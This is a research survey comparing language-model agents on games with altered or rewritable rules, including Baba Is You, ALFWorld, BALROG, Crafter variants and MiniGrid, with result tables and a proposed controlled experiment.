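The opening text also sets a goal that the agent can't alter. For *Baba Is You*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, add the currently active rules, $R_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t; R_t), \qquad R_t = \rho(s_t)$$

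Here $\rho$ stands for reading the rules off the tiles. If $R_t$ contains "wall is stop", a move into a wall does nothing. Without that rule, the same move puts Baba on the wall's square. Winning depends on $R_t$ too, because the player wins when something that "is you" reaches something that "is win".

The reading rule $\rho$ never changes. In the research version, no arrangement of tiles can make a diagonal row count as a rule or give "stop" a new meaning. We can therefore combine the two equations into $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t; \rho(s_t))$, so the next state depends only on the current state and the move, as in ALFWorld. A search program given $\rho$ can treat the tiles as ordinary objects and solve the game like any other puzzle.

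Rewriting the rules is hard for a language model because one push can change the effect of every later move. A fixed routine like ALFWorld's "find, heat, place" won't work from one level to the next.

*Baba Is You* also differs from ALFWorld in ways unrelated to rewriting rules. The player sees the whole board and doesn't have to search for objects, but must plan exact pushes on a grid, where a tile in a corner may be impossible to move. A model that does well in ALFWorld and badly in *Baba Is You* may therefore be failing at spatial planning rather than at rewriting rules.

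### The 2024 experiment

Cloos and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash without having them play the game. Each model received written instructions, ten images of boards with their winning plans, and one image of a new board. It explained the reasoning behind each example, described a general method and applied it to the new board.

The models had to answer with a complete plan of "break", "make" and "goto" steps, which counted only if it matched the stored solution exactly. They couldn't try a push and see what happened, but they also didn't have to work out the individual moves.

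The simplest boards needed only one step, going to the object named in the "is win" rule. Later versions added distractions, such as a second object or a loose word tile. GPT-4o gave the right answer every time on the first four versions. All three models did worst on the fifth, which had an extra "is win" rule about an object that wasn't on the board. They also did worse on average on boards with an added wall that had no effect.

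Combining rule changes was much harder. The examples covered three strategies:

- going straight to an object
- making a rule and then going to an object
- breaking a rule and then going to an object

The new boards required the model to break a rule, make another and then go to an object. All three models scored low on these boards, and they also scored low when the researchers held out a different strategy for the test.

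The hardest set had three rooms that looked alike but had different solutions. In one, the player had to break "wall is stop", make "wall is win" and walk into the wall. In another, Baba was trapped, and the "wall is stop" tiles were in a corner where the player couldn't push them out of line. The player had to replace "baba is you" with "key is you", take control of a key on the other side of the wall, and use it to make "door is win".

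On this set, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20.0%, GPT-4o 17.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.7%. Each model gave 75 answers (five for each of three rooms, repeated five times), of which 15, 13 and 11 were correct. The differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

Some of the mistakes had more to do with seeing the board than with understanding the rules. In one published answer, GPT-4o described a blue ball that wasn't in the image and said a key blocked the way to the door, although the path was clear. It then chose the imaginary ball as its goal. Poor vision probably lowered the scores. BALROG has a version of *Baba Is AI* that can describe the board in text, and most models did worse on it with images.

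### Do models cling to the usual meanings of words?

Xu and colleagues propose that language models fail at this game because of their prior associations with walls and lava. They call this problem semantic inertia, in which a model given a rule making lava safe still plans as if lava were deadly.

To measure this, they took 45 positions and compared the probability a model gave to two moves, one that followed from the rules on the board and one that fit the usual meaning of the words:

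$$\Delta P = P(\text{move that follows the rules}) - P(\text{move that fits the usual meaning})$$

A negative value means the model favored the usual meaning. The rules appeared either in plain English or as code.

| Model family | Smallest model, English | Largest model, English | Largest model, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| Qwen (0.6 to 32 billion) | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
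| Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.29 |

In English, larger models relied more on the usual meanings, and Xu and colleagues conclude that bigger models can be worse at this kind of reasoning. But their tests on complete levels don't show the same pattern. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20.0% of levels with unusual rules, compared with 6.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

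Those tests used three sets of levels. In the first, the rules matched the usual meanings of the words. In the second, the rules contradicted those meanings, as with "lava is safe". In the third, the player had to change the rules during the level. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Player | Usual meanings | Unusual meanings | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
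| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o with TheoryCoder, one model call | 24.4 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o with TheoryCoder, repeated corrections | 62.2 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| Xu and colleagues' trained model | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |
| People | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

When Sonnet 4.5 listed its moves, it solved 26 of 45 levels where words had their usual meanings but only 6 of 45 where they had unusual ones. That drop is too large to be chance, but semantic inertia may not fully explain it. People, who had watched a tutorial video, also did 13 points worse on the levels with unusual meanings. Some unusual rules make planning harder for anyone. For example, when "wall is you" is active, every wall moves at once. A better test of semantic inertia would use the same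 boards but replace the familiar words with invented ones, which have no usual meaning to override.

The lack of feedback also seems to have mattered a great deal. Sonnet and Gemini had to write a whole solution without testing any of it. In TheoryCoder, GPT-4o writes a program that simulates the current rules, and a planner uses the program to find the moves. With a single model call, TheoryCoder solved 13.3% of the levels with unusual meanings, the same as Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-4o could run the program and correct it over several rounds, the success rate rose to 53.3%, far higher than that of Sonnet or Gemini, which are newer models.

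### Training a model to read the rules

Xu and colleagues' own agent leaves planning to a search program, much as the ALFWorld agents LLM-DP and MemPlan leave it to a solver. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the board and writes a Python program that describes what each move would do under the current rules. The search program uses this description to look for a solution, first trying positions that bring the player closer to the goal, or closer to a word tile if there is no goal yet. When the rules change, the model writes a new description.

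The researchers trained the model on about 600 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same board layout $v$, but their rules contradict each other, such as "wall is stop" ($r^+$) and "wall is pass" ($r^-$). The correct programs, $c^+$ and $c^-$, are therefore different too. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log P(c^+ \mid v, r^+) - 2\log P(c^- \mid v, r^-)$$

A model that used the layout but not the rules would write the same program for both examples and get at least one wrong. The factor of 2 gives more weight to the unusual rule.

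On levels with unusual meanings, the model succeeded 75.6% of the time when trained with this objective and 60.0% with ordinary training. The difference was only about four points on levels with the usual meanings, as we would expect if the pairs mainly taught the model to read the rules. But the trained model's lead over Sonnet and Gemini is weak evidence of which model is more capable in general, because only the trained model had practiced on this benchmark.

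### Words as things and words as names

van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, give a different diagnosis. They tested six models on 14 simple levels with three kinds of prompt, and also fine-tuned two models for the game. GPT-4o did best, but it misjudged which rules it could break.

The researchers suggest that the models confused using a word with mentioning it. The player can push a "wall" tile, but the word on it refers to other objects on the board, so pushing the tile doesn't move any walls. The models also had trouble reading the grid, and neither problem depends on what walls normally do.

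Xu and colleagues cite this study to support the broader claim that planning success in static environments does not carry over to worlds where an agent has to redefine what things are. The claim directly concerns ALFWorld, which they cite just beforehand, along with ReAct, as an example of work on text-based games. But van Wetten and colleagues didn't test their models in a fixed-rule world, so their results can't show whether success there would carry over.

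Xu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it tested the same models with usual and unusual rules in the same game. It shows that a model can handle familiar rules and still fail with unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show whether a model that is good at ALFWorld will be good at *Baba Is You*.

### From one level to eight

The commercial game starts with eight introductory levels. *Baba is Agent*, a May 2026 test of language models, includes notes on how to solve each one. In the table, pushing a rock into a water tile removes both, and touching a "defeat" object destroys the player.

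| Level | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Move right eight times, pushing a rock out of the way |
| 1 | Break "wall is stop", then make "flag is win" or "wall is win" |
| 2 | Make "flag is win" in the same layout, where flags now act as the walls |
| 3 | Clear the water with a rock, then make "rock is win" |
| 4 | Break "skull is defeat" to get past a ring of skulls |
| 5 | Make the lava pushable |
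| 6 | Make "wall is you" to control walls that are already beyond the skulls |
| 7 | Push tiles out of a maze of grass, then make "flag is win" using the "is" from "baba is you" |

In mid-2025, even level 1 was too hard for most models. According to *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of commercial video games, models without built-in reasoning typically only broke "wall is stop", and largely by accident. Only two reasoning models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make a valid winning rule.

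*Baba is Eval*, a developer's blog post from July 2025, describes connecting Claude 4 to the game Baba Is You. The model, which later testers identify as Sonnet 4, could read the board as text and send moves. It reliably solved only level 0. After that, it lost track of the rules, overlooked blocked paths and didn't detect when it could no longer win. To make a video of the model solving level 1, the developer gave it the moves one by one, and it then supplied reasons for them.

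Ten months later, *Baba is Agent* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight levels, GPT-5.5 seven and Claude Opus 4.7 five. Each model had one attempt per level, limited to 20 minutes. The models had tools that listed the active rules and found the shortest path to a chosen square, so they didn't have to work these out themselves.

### The July 2026 tests

In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski gave the models a simpler set of tools. They copied the levels and the game's logic into a testing program. A model could make moves, undo them, restart the level or display the board as text. After each set of moves, it saw what had changed.

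Fifteen models attempted the introductory levels, with three attempts at each level and 60 minutes per attempt. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on all 24 attempts, which is impressive but covers only eight different puzzles. Another five models solved every level at least once. The weakest model succeeded on only 25% of its attempts, so the tools alone didn't make the game easy.

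These levels include both tricks from the difficult rooms of 2024. One way to solve level 1 is to make "wall is win", and in level 6 the player must take control of something on the far side of a barrier. In levels 2 and 6, the player also has to treat flags as walls, or walls as the player's own body. The three best models evidently managed this despite the usual meanings of these words.

The next stage, called the Lake, has longer puzzles. Migdał and Grabowski gave seven models one attempt per level, with effectively no time limit. They also switched most of the models to different harnesses, because the original harness discarded a model's reasoning after every turn. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 of 14 levels. Both failed on a bonus level called Sunken Temple.

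For comparison, the researchers timed a recording of Vinny, a Twitch streamer, playing the game on its release day. He solved all 14 levels, most in under three minutes each. He was about four times faster than Fable 5 and 13 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This comparison includes only one person, and the models' speed also depends on the companies that run them. Vinny had the advantage of playing the levels in order and learning from each one, while the models started every level with no memory of the others. But a first-time player has to learn how the word tiles work, which the models may already have read about.

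### Did the models remember the solutions?

Walkthroughs for *Baba Is You* have been online for years, so a model could have learned the solutions in training. Migdał and Grabowski looked for signs of this in the records of all 522 winning runs, apparently using Claude Fable 5 to read them.

The instructions didn't name the game or the level, but models recognized *Baba Is You* from the board. Some tried to recall the level's name and got it wrong. On a level called Jelly Throne, Gemini 3.5 Flash misidentified the level as "Prison" and failed with that level's solution. Only one winning run recalled a walkthrough, but it was for a different level, so the model went back to trying things until it won. The models had internet access, but none looked up the answers.

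A model could still use something it remembers without writing it down, so searching the records can't rule out memorization. The models took tens of minutes to find solutions, which is further evidence against memorization, because a model that already knew a solution wouldn't need that long. *Baba is Eval* suggests player-made levels as a cleaner test, since most of them don't have published solutions.

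Knowing the mechanics did help. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, correctly recalled that the player wins immediately if the same object is both "you" and "win". These results therefore concern rewriting rules of a familiar kind, and aren't evidence that a model can discover how an unknown game works. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark that aims to test that ability, using unfamiliar games without instructions.

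### Results from August 2026

More models caught up within weeks. Migdał and Grabowski report in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good* that Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every introductory attempt for less than half of what Fable 5 had cost. Migdał (2026) then added several August releases in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. His table lists 15 Lake levels instead of 14, and the times and costs include failed levels.

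| Model | Introductory attempts solved | Lake levels solved | Time on the Lake | Cost of the Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $62 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 13 | 8 h 57 min | $102 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 13 | 20 h 16 min | $46 |
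| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 75% | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8 | 5 h 58 min | $58 |

No model solved Sunken Temple. Gemini 3.7 Flash worked on it for four hours at a cost of $30, more money than it spent on the other 14 levels combined. No model attempted the rest of the game in these tests. Each Lake result comes from a single attempt, so a difference of one level means little.

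Comparing two versions of Gemini Flash helps show how much of the progress comes from the models. With the same harness and puzzles, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved six Lake levels and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 14, although, to save money, the researchers cut short most of the older model's unsuccessful attempts. Comparisons with the older studies are harder because the 2024 models worked from an image without feedback. None of the 2026 models were tested that way, and the 2026 tests didn't include Xu and colleagues' levels. A current model might still do badly if it had to write out a whole solution without trying any moves.

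### Thinking and trying

Being able to test moves helps only if a model uses that ability well. On the introductory levels, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 111 turns per attempt, while Fable 5 averaged six. On some Lake levels, Gemini made hundreds of attempts without getting closer to a solution.

Other models had the opposite problem. Fable 5 failed only once in July, when it tried to work out Sunken Temple entirely in its reasoning and reached the length limit before making a move. GPT-5.5 Pro, a model designed to think for longer, struggled with levels that other top models could solve.

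High scores on other benchmarks didn't guarantee success here either. Migdał and Grabowski found that Grok 4.5 did well on standard benchmarks but succeeded in only 75% of introductory attempts. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and general knowledge, but succeeded in just 21% of attempts. Migdał read its transcripts and found that it tried to solve levels in one go, without exploring the board.

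## Does the same agent do worse when the rules are altered or rewritable?

An agent often does worse when the rules are altered or rewritable, but the rules account for only part of the drop. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the clearest cases, solved about half of one set of grid puzzles but almost none of two similar sets in which a door or a box worked in an unexpected way. Comparisons between different games are much less informative. In 2024, most models scored higher on *Baba Is AI*, where the player can rewrite the rules, than on TextWorld's fixed-rule games.

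Comparing scores from separate papers can't show whether altered or rewritable rules make an agent do worse. GPT-4o's reported ALFWorld scores range from 0% to 93.3%, depending mostly on the prompt and the command format. Because scores vary this much within ALFWorld, a lower score in a world with different rules may have nothing to do with the rules. Studies that run the same agent in both kinds of world remove some of this variation, but not all.

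### The same models in TextWorld and *Baba Is AI*

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) ran 12 models on six games. Every model received the rules, a list of actions and its last 16 observations, with no solved examples. *Baba Is AI* is the only one of the six in which the player can change the rules. BabyAI consists of short errands on a grid, Crafter is a survival game, and MiniHack has dungeon mazes, fights and puzzles.

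The table gives average scores out of 100 for the text versions. It omits two Gemini models because Google's safety filter blocked TextWorld's harmless descriptions. It also omits the dungeon game NetHack, where no model got beyond 1.6%.

| Model | BabyAI | TextWorld | *Baba Is AI* | Crafter | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 39.3 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 15.0 |
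| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 | 11.2 | 43.9 | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.0 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 6.1 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |

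Seven of the ten models scored higher on *Baba Is AI* than on TextWorld. Llama 3.2 90B scored 33 points higher, far too large a gap to be chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored five or six points lower on *Baba Is AI*, which could easily be chance.

These results don't show that rewriting rules is easier than following them, because the games differ in too many other ways. The TextWorld games were large. In one, the agent had to find a coin in a 40-room house, at least 20 steps from the start, and GPT-4o succeeded once in 20 attempts. The *Baba Is AI* prompt listed the active rules and advised the model to break them or form new ones. The scoring favored TextWorld, which gave partial credit, while each *Baba Is AI* puzzle earned 0 or 100. Paglieri and colleagues report only one average for all 40 *Baba Is AI* puzzles, so we can't tell how models did on the puzzles that required the most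 rewriting.

Games with fixed rules can be just as hard. In MiniHack's version of Sokoban, the player pushes four boulders onto four targets. The rules are simple and never change, but no model solved a single puzzle. Difficulty with spatial planning alone can therefore produce a score of zero.

The format of the observations also affects scores. When Paglieri and colleagues added a picture of the board to the text, Llama 3.2 90B's score on *Baba Is AI* fell from 43.9 to 21.9 and GPT-4o's from 33.7 to 18.6, although the puzzles and rules were the same. *GlyphBench* (2026) compared BALROG's text descriptions with a grid of symbols. On MiniHack, OpenAI's Astra scored 65% with BALROG's format and 85% with the grid. The best MiniHack score in 2024 was 15% with text alone and 22.5% with images added, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

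### One agent in four worlds

*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) tested the same agents on ALFWorld and three of BALROG's games to find better ways for an agent to store its experience. GPT-5 wrote a series of memory programs, tested each on practice tasks, and built new versions from earlier ones. The agent then used the best program to attempt unfamiliar tasks in the same world.

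The table gives success rates in percent. It also includes two memory systems designed by people. One retrieves the most similar past game, and the other, Dynamic Cheatsheet, keeps a single growing set of notes.

| Agent | ALFWorld | TextWorld | *Baba Is AI* | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no memory | 2.9 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, learned memory program | 12.4 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
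| GPT-5-mini, no memory | 67.6 | 60.5 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, similar past game | 80.0 | 67.0 | 30.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 78.6 | 57.8 | 38.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, learned memory program | 87.1 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

Without memory, GPT-5-mini's success rate was 46 points lower on *Baba Is AI* than on ALFWorld. The published percentages fit a test of only 14 puzzles, each played three times, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. Replacing GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini raised the success rate by 65 points on ALFWorld's household tasks but by only 12 on *Baba Is AI*.

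Difficulty with spatial planning could explain GPT-5-mini's poor result on *Baba Is AI* at least as well as difficulty with rule changes. The agent did even worse on MiniHack, where the player can't rewrite the rules. Both require it to work out moves on a grid from descriptions of where things are, while in ALFWorld and TextWorld one command takes it to a named place or into the next room.

Experience also helped in *Baba Is AI*, where the player can rewrite the rules. The learned memory program raised GPT-5-mini's success rate there by more than half, a larger proportional gain than on ALFWorld, though this was only about five more successes in 42 attempts. The programs for ALFWorld and TextWorld stored details such as room layouts and the relative positions of objects, while those for *Baba Is AI* and MiniHack stored general strategies. A record of wall positions is of little use if the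 next puzzle has different walls and the player can make them passable.

### Altering the rules of a survival game

A fairer test changes the rules of one game and keeps everything else the same. Mars does this with Crafter, the survival game in BALROG. It can alter the terrain, the conditions for survival, or the task dependencies (which tools and materials an action requires). For example, cows shoot arrows at the player in one altered world, and eating a cow may no longer improve the player's health in another.

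Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, tested an agent on both ALFWorld and Mars. It learns the rules of each world without any change to the language model:

1. Before acting, the language model predicts whether the action will succeed.
2. The program compares the predictions with what happened.
3. The model proposes rules from the real results, such as that making a tool fails if no table is nearby.
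4. The model turns each rule into a short Python function. When the function applies, its answer overrides the model's prediction.
5. The program keeps the rules that correct the most mistakes and drops the rest.

The last step solves a coverage problem. Let $D_r$ be the set of wrong predictions that rule $r$ corrects, and let $l$ be the number of rules the agent may keep. The program looks for the set

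$$\mathcal{R}^* = \arg\max_{|\mathcal{R}| \le l}\ \Big|\bigcup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D_r\Big|$$

Suppose the model made ten wrong predictions. Rule A corrects six of them, rule B corrects five of the same six, and rule C corrects three others. The program picks A first and then C, and drops B because A already corrects the same errors. Without this pruning, the average reward on Mars fell from 6.7 to 1.5 because the rules were noisy or contradicted each other.

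WALL-E 2.0 solved 98% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, compared with 74% for ReAct. On Mars, it averaged only 15.3% across all worlds, but it scored just 20.3% even in the unmodified game, so the altered rules don't account for most of the apparent gap between the two benchmarks. The percentages also measure different things, since the Mars score combines success rates on many achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones.

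The reward is easier to interpret. An agent earns one point for each achievement and 0.1 for each health point recovered, and loses 0.1 for each health point lost. The table includes DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program.

| What changed | DreamerV3 | ReAct | WALL-E 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 | 13.8 |
| Task dependencies | 8.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
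| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 9.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| All three | 5.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Altered rules don't always make a game harder. WALL-E 2.0 scored considerably higher in the altered survival world than in the ordinary one, although its results there varied widely with the number of cows near the starting point. Changes to the task dependencies hurt performance more, probably because an agent that is wrong about which tool it needs will fail at every later step.

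DreamerV3's losses are a rough guide to how much harder each altered world is in itself, because it trained from scratch in each one for a million steps and had no language model's expectations about cows or tools. When the terrain and task dependencies changed, all three agents lost about 40% of their reward, so that world was probably just harder. When survival and task dependencies changed, DreamerV3 lost 17%, ReAct 81% and WALL-E 2.0 66%. Most of the language-model agents' loss in that world probably came from wrong expectations and too little time to correct them. WALL-E 2.0 had only 5,600 steps to learn the new rules, less than 1% of what DreamerV3 had.

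### A key that stops working

In Mars, an agent has to learn how a strange world works. A world that changes after the agent has learned it poses a different problem. WALL-E 2.0 keeps rules according to how many past mistakes they correct, so it could keep an outdated rule because that rule still explains old results.

EvoBelief, the agent built by Wang and colleagues, has a procedure for dropping such rules. It stores each rule in the form

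$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds and the agent takes action $A$, it should observe $Y$. A surprising result leads the agent to propose a hypothesis, but the hypothesis can't guide its plans yet. The agent must first confirm it with at least two different objects or sets of objects, in at least two different episodes. If a counterexample turns up later, the agent narrows the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule stops guiding decisions, and after repeated counterexamples with no remaining support, the agent retires it.

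In ALFWorld, EvoBelief learned that it could cool an object only while holding it at the fridge. It formed this rule while handling bread, confirmed it with lettuce and then used it with a mug, going to the fridge first and finishing in ten decisions. A control agent with the same language model but no access to learned rules tried to cool the mug at a countertop. It never recovered from the failure and used up all 50 decisions.

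For the changing world, Wang and colleagues used MiniGrid, a grid world with two rooms, a locked door, three keys and a box in the far room. In each of 40 consecutive episodes, the agent had 24 steps to get through the door and lift the box. The blue key opened the door in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the last 20, with no announcement of the change. The red key matched the door's color but never worked.

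The researchers made three versions:

- In the basic version, the agent only had to find the right key.
- In the closed-door version, the box could be lifted only if the door was shut and the agent's hands were empty.
- In the two-stage version, the key unlocked the door but didn't open it. The agent had to put the key down and try the door again.

The table gives success rates in percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, without a memory of past observations and actions.

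| World | Control | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 42.5 | 66.4 |
| Basic MiniGrid, before the switch | 48.3 | 83.3 |
| Basic MiniGrid, after the switch | 50.0 | 78.3 |
| Closed-door version, before | 0.0 | 61.7 |
| Closed-door version, after | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Two-stage version, before | 1.7 | 78.3 |
| Two-stage version, after | 0.0 | 81.7 |

The control agent did about as well in basic MiniGrid as in ALFWorld, but it failed almost completely in the other two versions. All three versions have the same rooms, wording and step limit, so spatial difficulty can't explain much of the drop. The harder versions take a few more actions, but EvoBelief's success rates show that 24 steps are usually enough for an agent that knows the rules. The main cause must be that the rules were unexpected and hidden.

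The short limit made this worse. In one closed-door episode, a ReAct agent opened the door on its 14th step, entered the far room and tried to lift the box three times without closing the door behind it. Wang and colleagues chose a limit that was too short for an agent to discover the missing step by chance. With more time, the control agent might have found it, so its score of zero is evidence that it couldn't solve the puzzle quickly but doesn't show that it could never learn the rule.

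### How much does a change cost, and how fast do agents recover?

A rule change hurts only an agent that has come to rely on the old rule. Changing the key made no difference to the control agent in basic MiniGrid because it had never learned which key worked.

EvoBelief's success rate there fell from 83.3% to 78.3%, a difference of three episodes out of 60. In the other two versions, its success rate rose after the change. These averages underestimate the immediate drop in performance, because the first 20 episodes include some in which the agent was still learning the original rules, and the last 20 include some after it had recovered.

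One series of closed-door episodes shows the drop more clearly. The agent's rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the agent discarded the evidence from before the switch. It succeeded again in episode 24. In episode 26, it confirmed a new rule about the green key and used that rule to plan for the rest of the series. In every closed-door and two-stage series used in development, the success rate over the last dozen episodes was at least as high as before the switch.

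Recovery depended on experiments, meaning actions the agent took only to settle a question about the rules. EvoBelief solved 79.2% of the closed-door and two-stage puzzles in the development set with experiments and 0.4% without them, the same as when it had no learned rules. Requiring the agent to confirm a rule before using it raised success only from 68.3% to 69.6%, probably because nothing in these puzzles happens at random, so a rule that works once will usually work again.

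EvoBelief is designed for this kind of problem, and other agents adapt less well. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to discover hidden rules that changed over time, and remained limited in both exploring and adapting. But that benchmark mainly measures how much an agent explores, so it can't show whether the agents ran too few experiments or chose unhelpful ones.

### Unfamiliar words and missing feedback

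An altered world often uses words in unfamiliar ways, which could confuse a language model even if it understood the rules. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping all the color and room names in MiniGrid's descriptions. On a new set of closed-door and two-stage puzzles, EvoBelief solved 69.6% with the original names and 80.8% with the swapped ones. The control agent's success rate also rose, from 1.3% to 7.1%, so misleading names can't explain its failure.

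These were still ordinary words for colors and rooms. The planning benchmark PlanBench goes further with a version of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld that keeps the rules but gives the actions unrelated names. A lower score on this version would be evidence that a model depends on familiar words, but not that it has trouble with altered rules.

Feedback probably matters more than names. On Xu and colleagues' *Baba Is You* levels with unusual rules, GPT-4o did far better when it could test and correct its program, even with the same rules. An agent also needs to know which rules apply. In *Baba Is You* the rules are displayed on the board and the agent must work out what follows from them, whereas in MiniGrid they are hidden and the agent must first notice that something is wrong. A model could be good at reasoning from stated rules and bad at detecting hidden ones, or the reverse.

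### A test that would isolate the rule change

None of these studies changed only the rules of ALFWorld. The closest model for such a test comes from Ye and colleagues, who made three altered versions of ALFWorld from the same 274 games, each changing one aspect of the environment while keeping the underlying tasks. One version adds several extra books to a game about finding a particular book, which makes the search harder without changing what any command does. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) instead combines hidden rules, shifting dynamics, noisy signals and sudden teleportation in one game. This is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

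Ye and colleagues' approach would also work for the effects of actions. ALFWorld's "heat" and "cool" commands would give the answer away, so the test would replace them, along with "clean", with one neutral command, such as "use fridge 1 on apple 1". The reply would report what happened to the apple. Each game would then have six versions with the same objects in the same places:

| Version | How the appliances work | What the prompt says |
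|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The microwave heats, the fridge cools and the sink cleans | All the effects |
| Renamed | The same, but the appliances have invented names | All the effects |
| Altered, announced | The microwave cools, the fridge cleans and the sink heats | All the effects |
| Altered, hidden | The same as in the announced version | Nothing about the effects |
| Extra step | Ordinary effects, but the agent must switch an appliance on first | All the effects and the extra step |
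| Rewritable | The agent must choose an appliance's effect before using it | How to choose the effect |

If $S$ is the success rate in each version, three differences separate the possible causes:

$$\text{cost of unfamiliar words} = S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{renamed}}$$

$$\text{cost of contradicting expectations} = S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{announced}}$$

$$\text{cost of discovering the rules} = S_{\text{announced}} - S_{\text{hidden}}$$

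The effect of rewriting the rules is the difference between the last two versions in the table. Both require one more command than the ordinary game, so a longer plan can't explain that difference. Spatial difficulty is the same in every version, because "go to" reaches any appliance in one step. The harness must also treat every version alike, so if it lists the valid commands in one, it should list them in all.

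The 134 unseen tasks include 75 that involve cleaning, heating or cooling, which is enough to detect a fairly small effect if the agent plays the same games in each version. Suppose the agent solves six of these games only under the original rules and none only under the changed rules, a drop of eight percentage points. If the change made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$).

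To measure recovery, the researchers could give two copies of an agent the same series of games and change the rules halfway through for only one of them. The gap in performance right after the change would show the initial drop, and the number of games until the gap closed would show how fast the agent adapts. This would avoid the problem with MiniGrid's averages, where learning in the first half hides the drop.

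The games after the change should also differ from one another, so that an agent can't succeed by repeating a solution. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes ten games that repeat exactly and ten that change their visible details but keep the same core rule. Some of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, a worker gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, which an agent can discover only by trying something it would normally avoid.

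The strongest models would probably do almost as well in the announced and rewritable versions, since several can now solve nearly all the early *Baba Is You* levels. Performance in the hidden version is harder to predict, because ALFWorld's usual 50-step limit leaves enough time to try all three appliances, but an agent with a strong prior that the microwave heats food may keep using it.

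## How much of a score belongs to the harness?

The harness's share of a score varies and can be very large. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, three of the best models of late 2026 scored 30 to 48 points higher when the harness kept their earlier reasoning than when they had to rely on their own notes. Changing the harness also changed which model came first. The model still matters a great deal. With the notes-only harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November.

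### Games that explain nothing

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Each turn, the agent receives the grid and chooses one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, select a cell or undo its last move. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to discover the goal and the rules by acting, whereas ALFWorld states the goal and *Baba Is You* displays its rules on the board.

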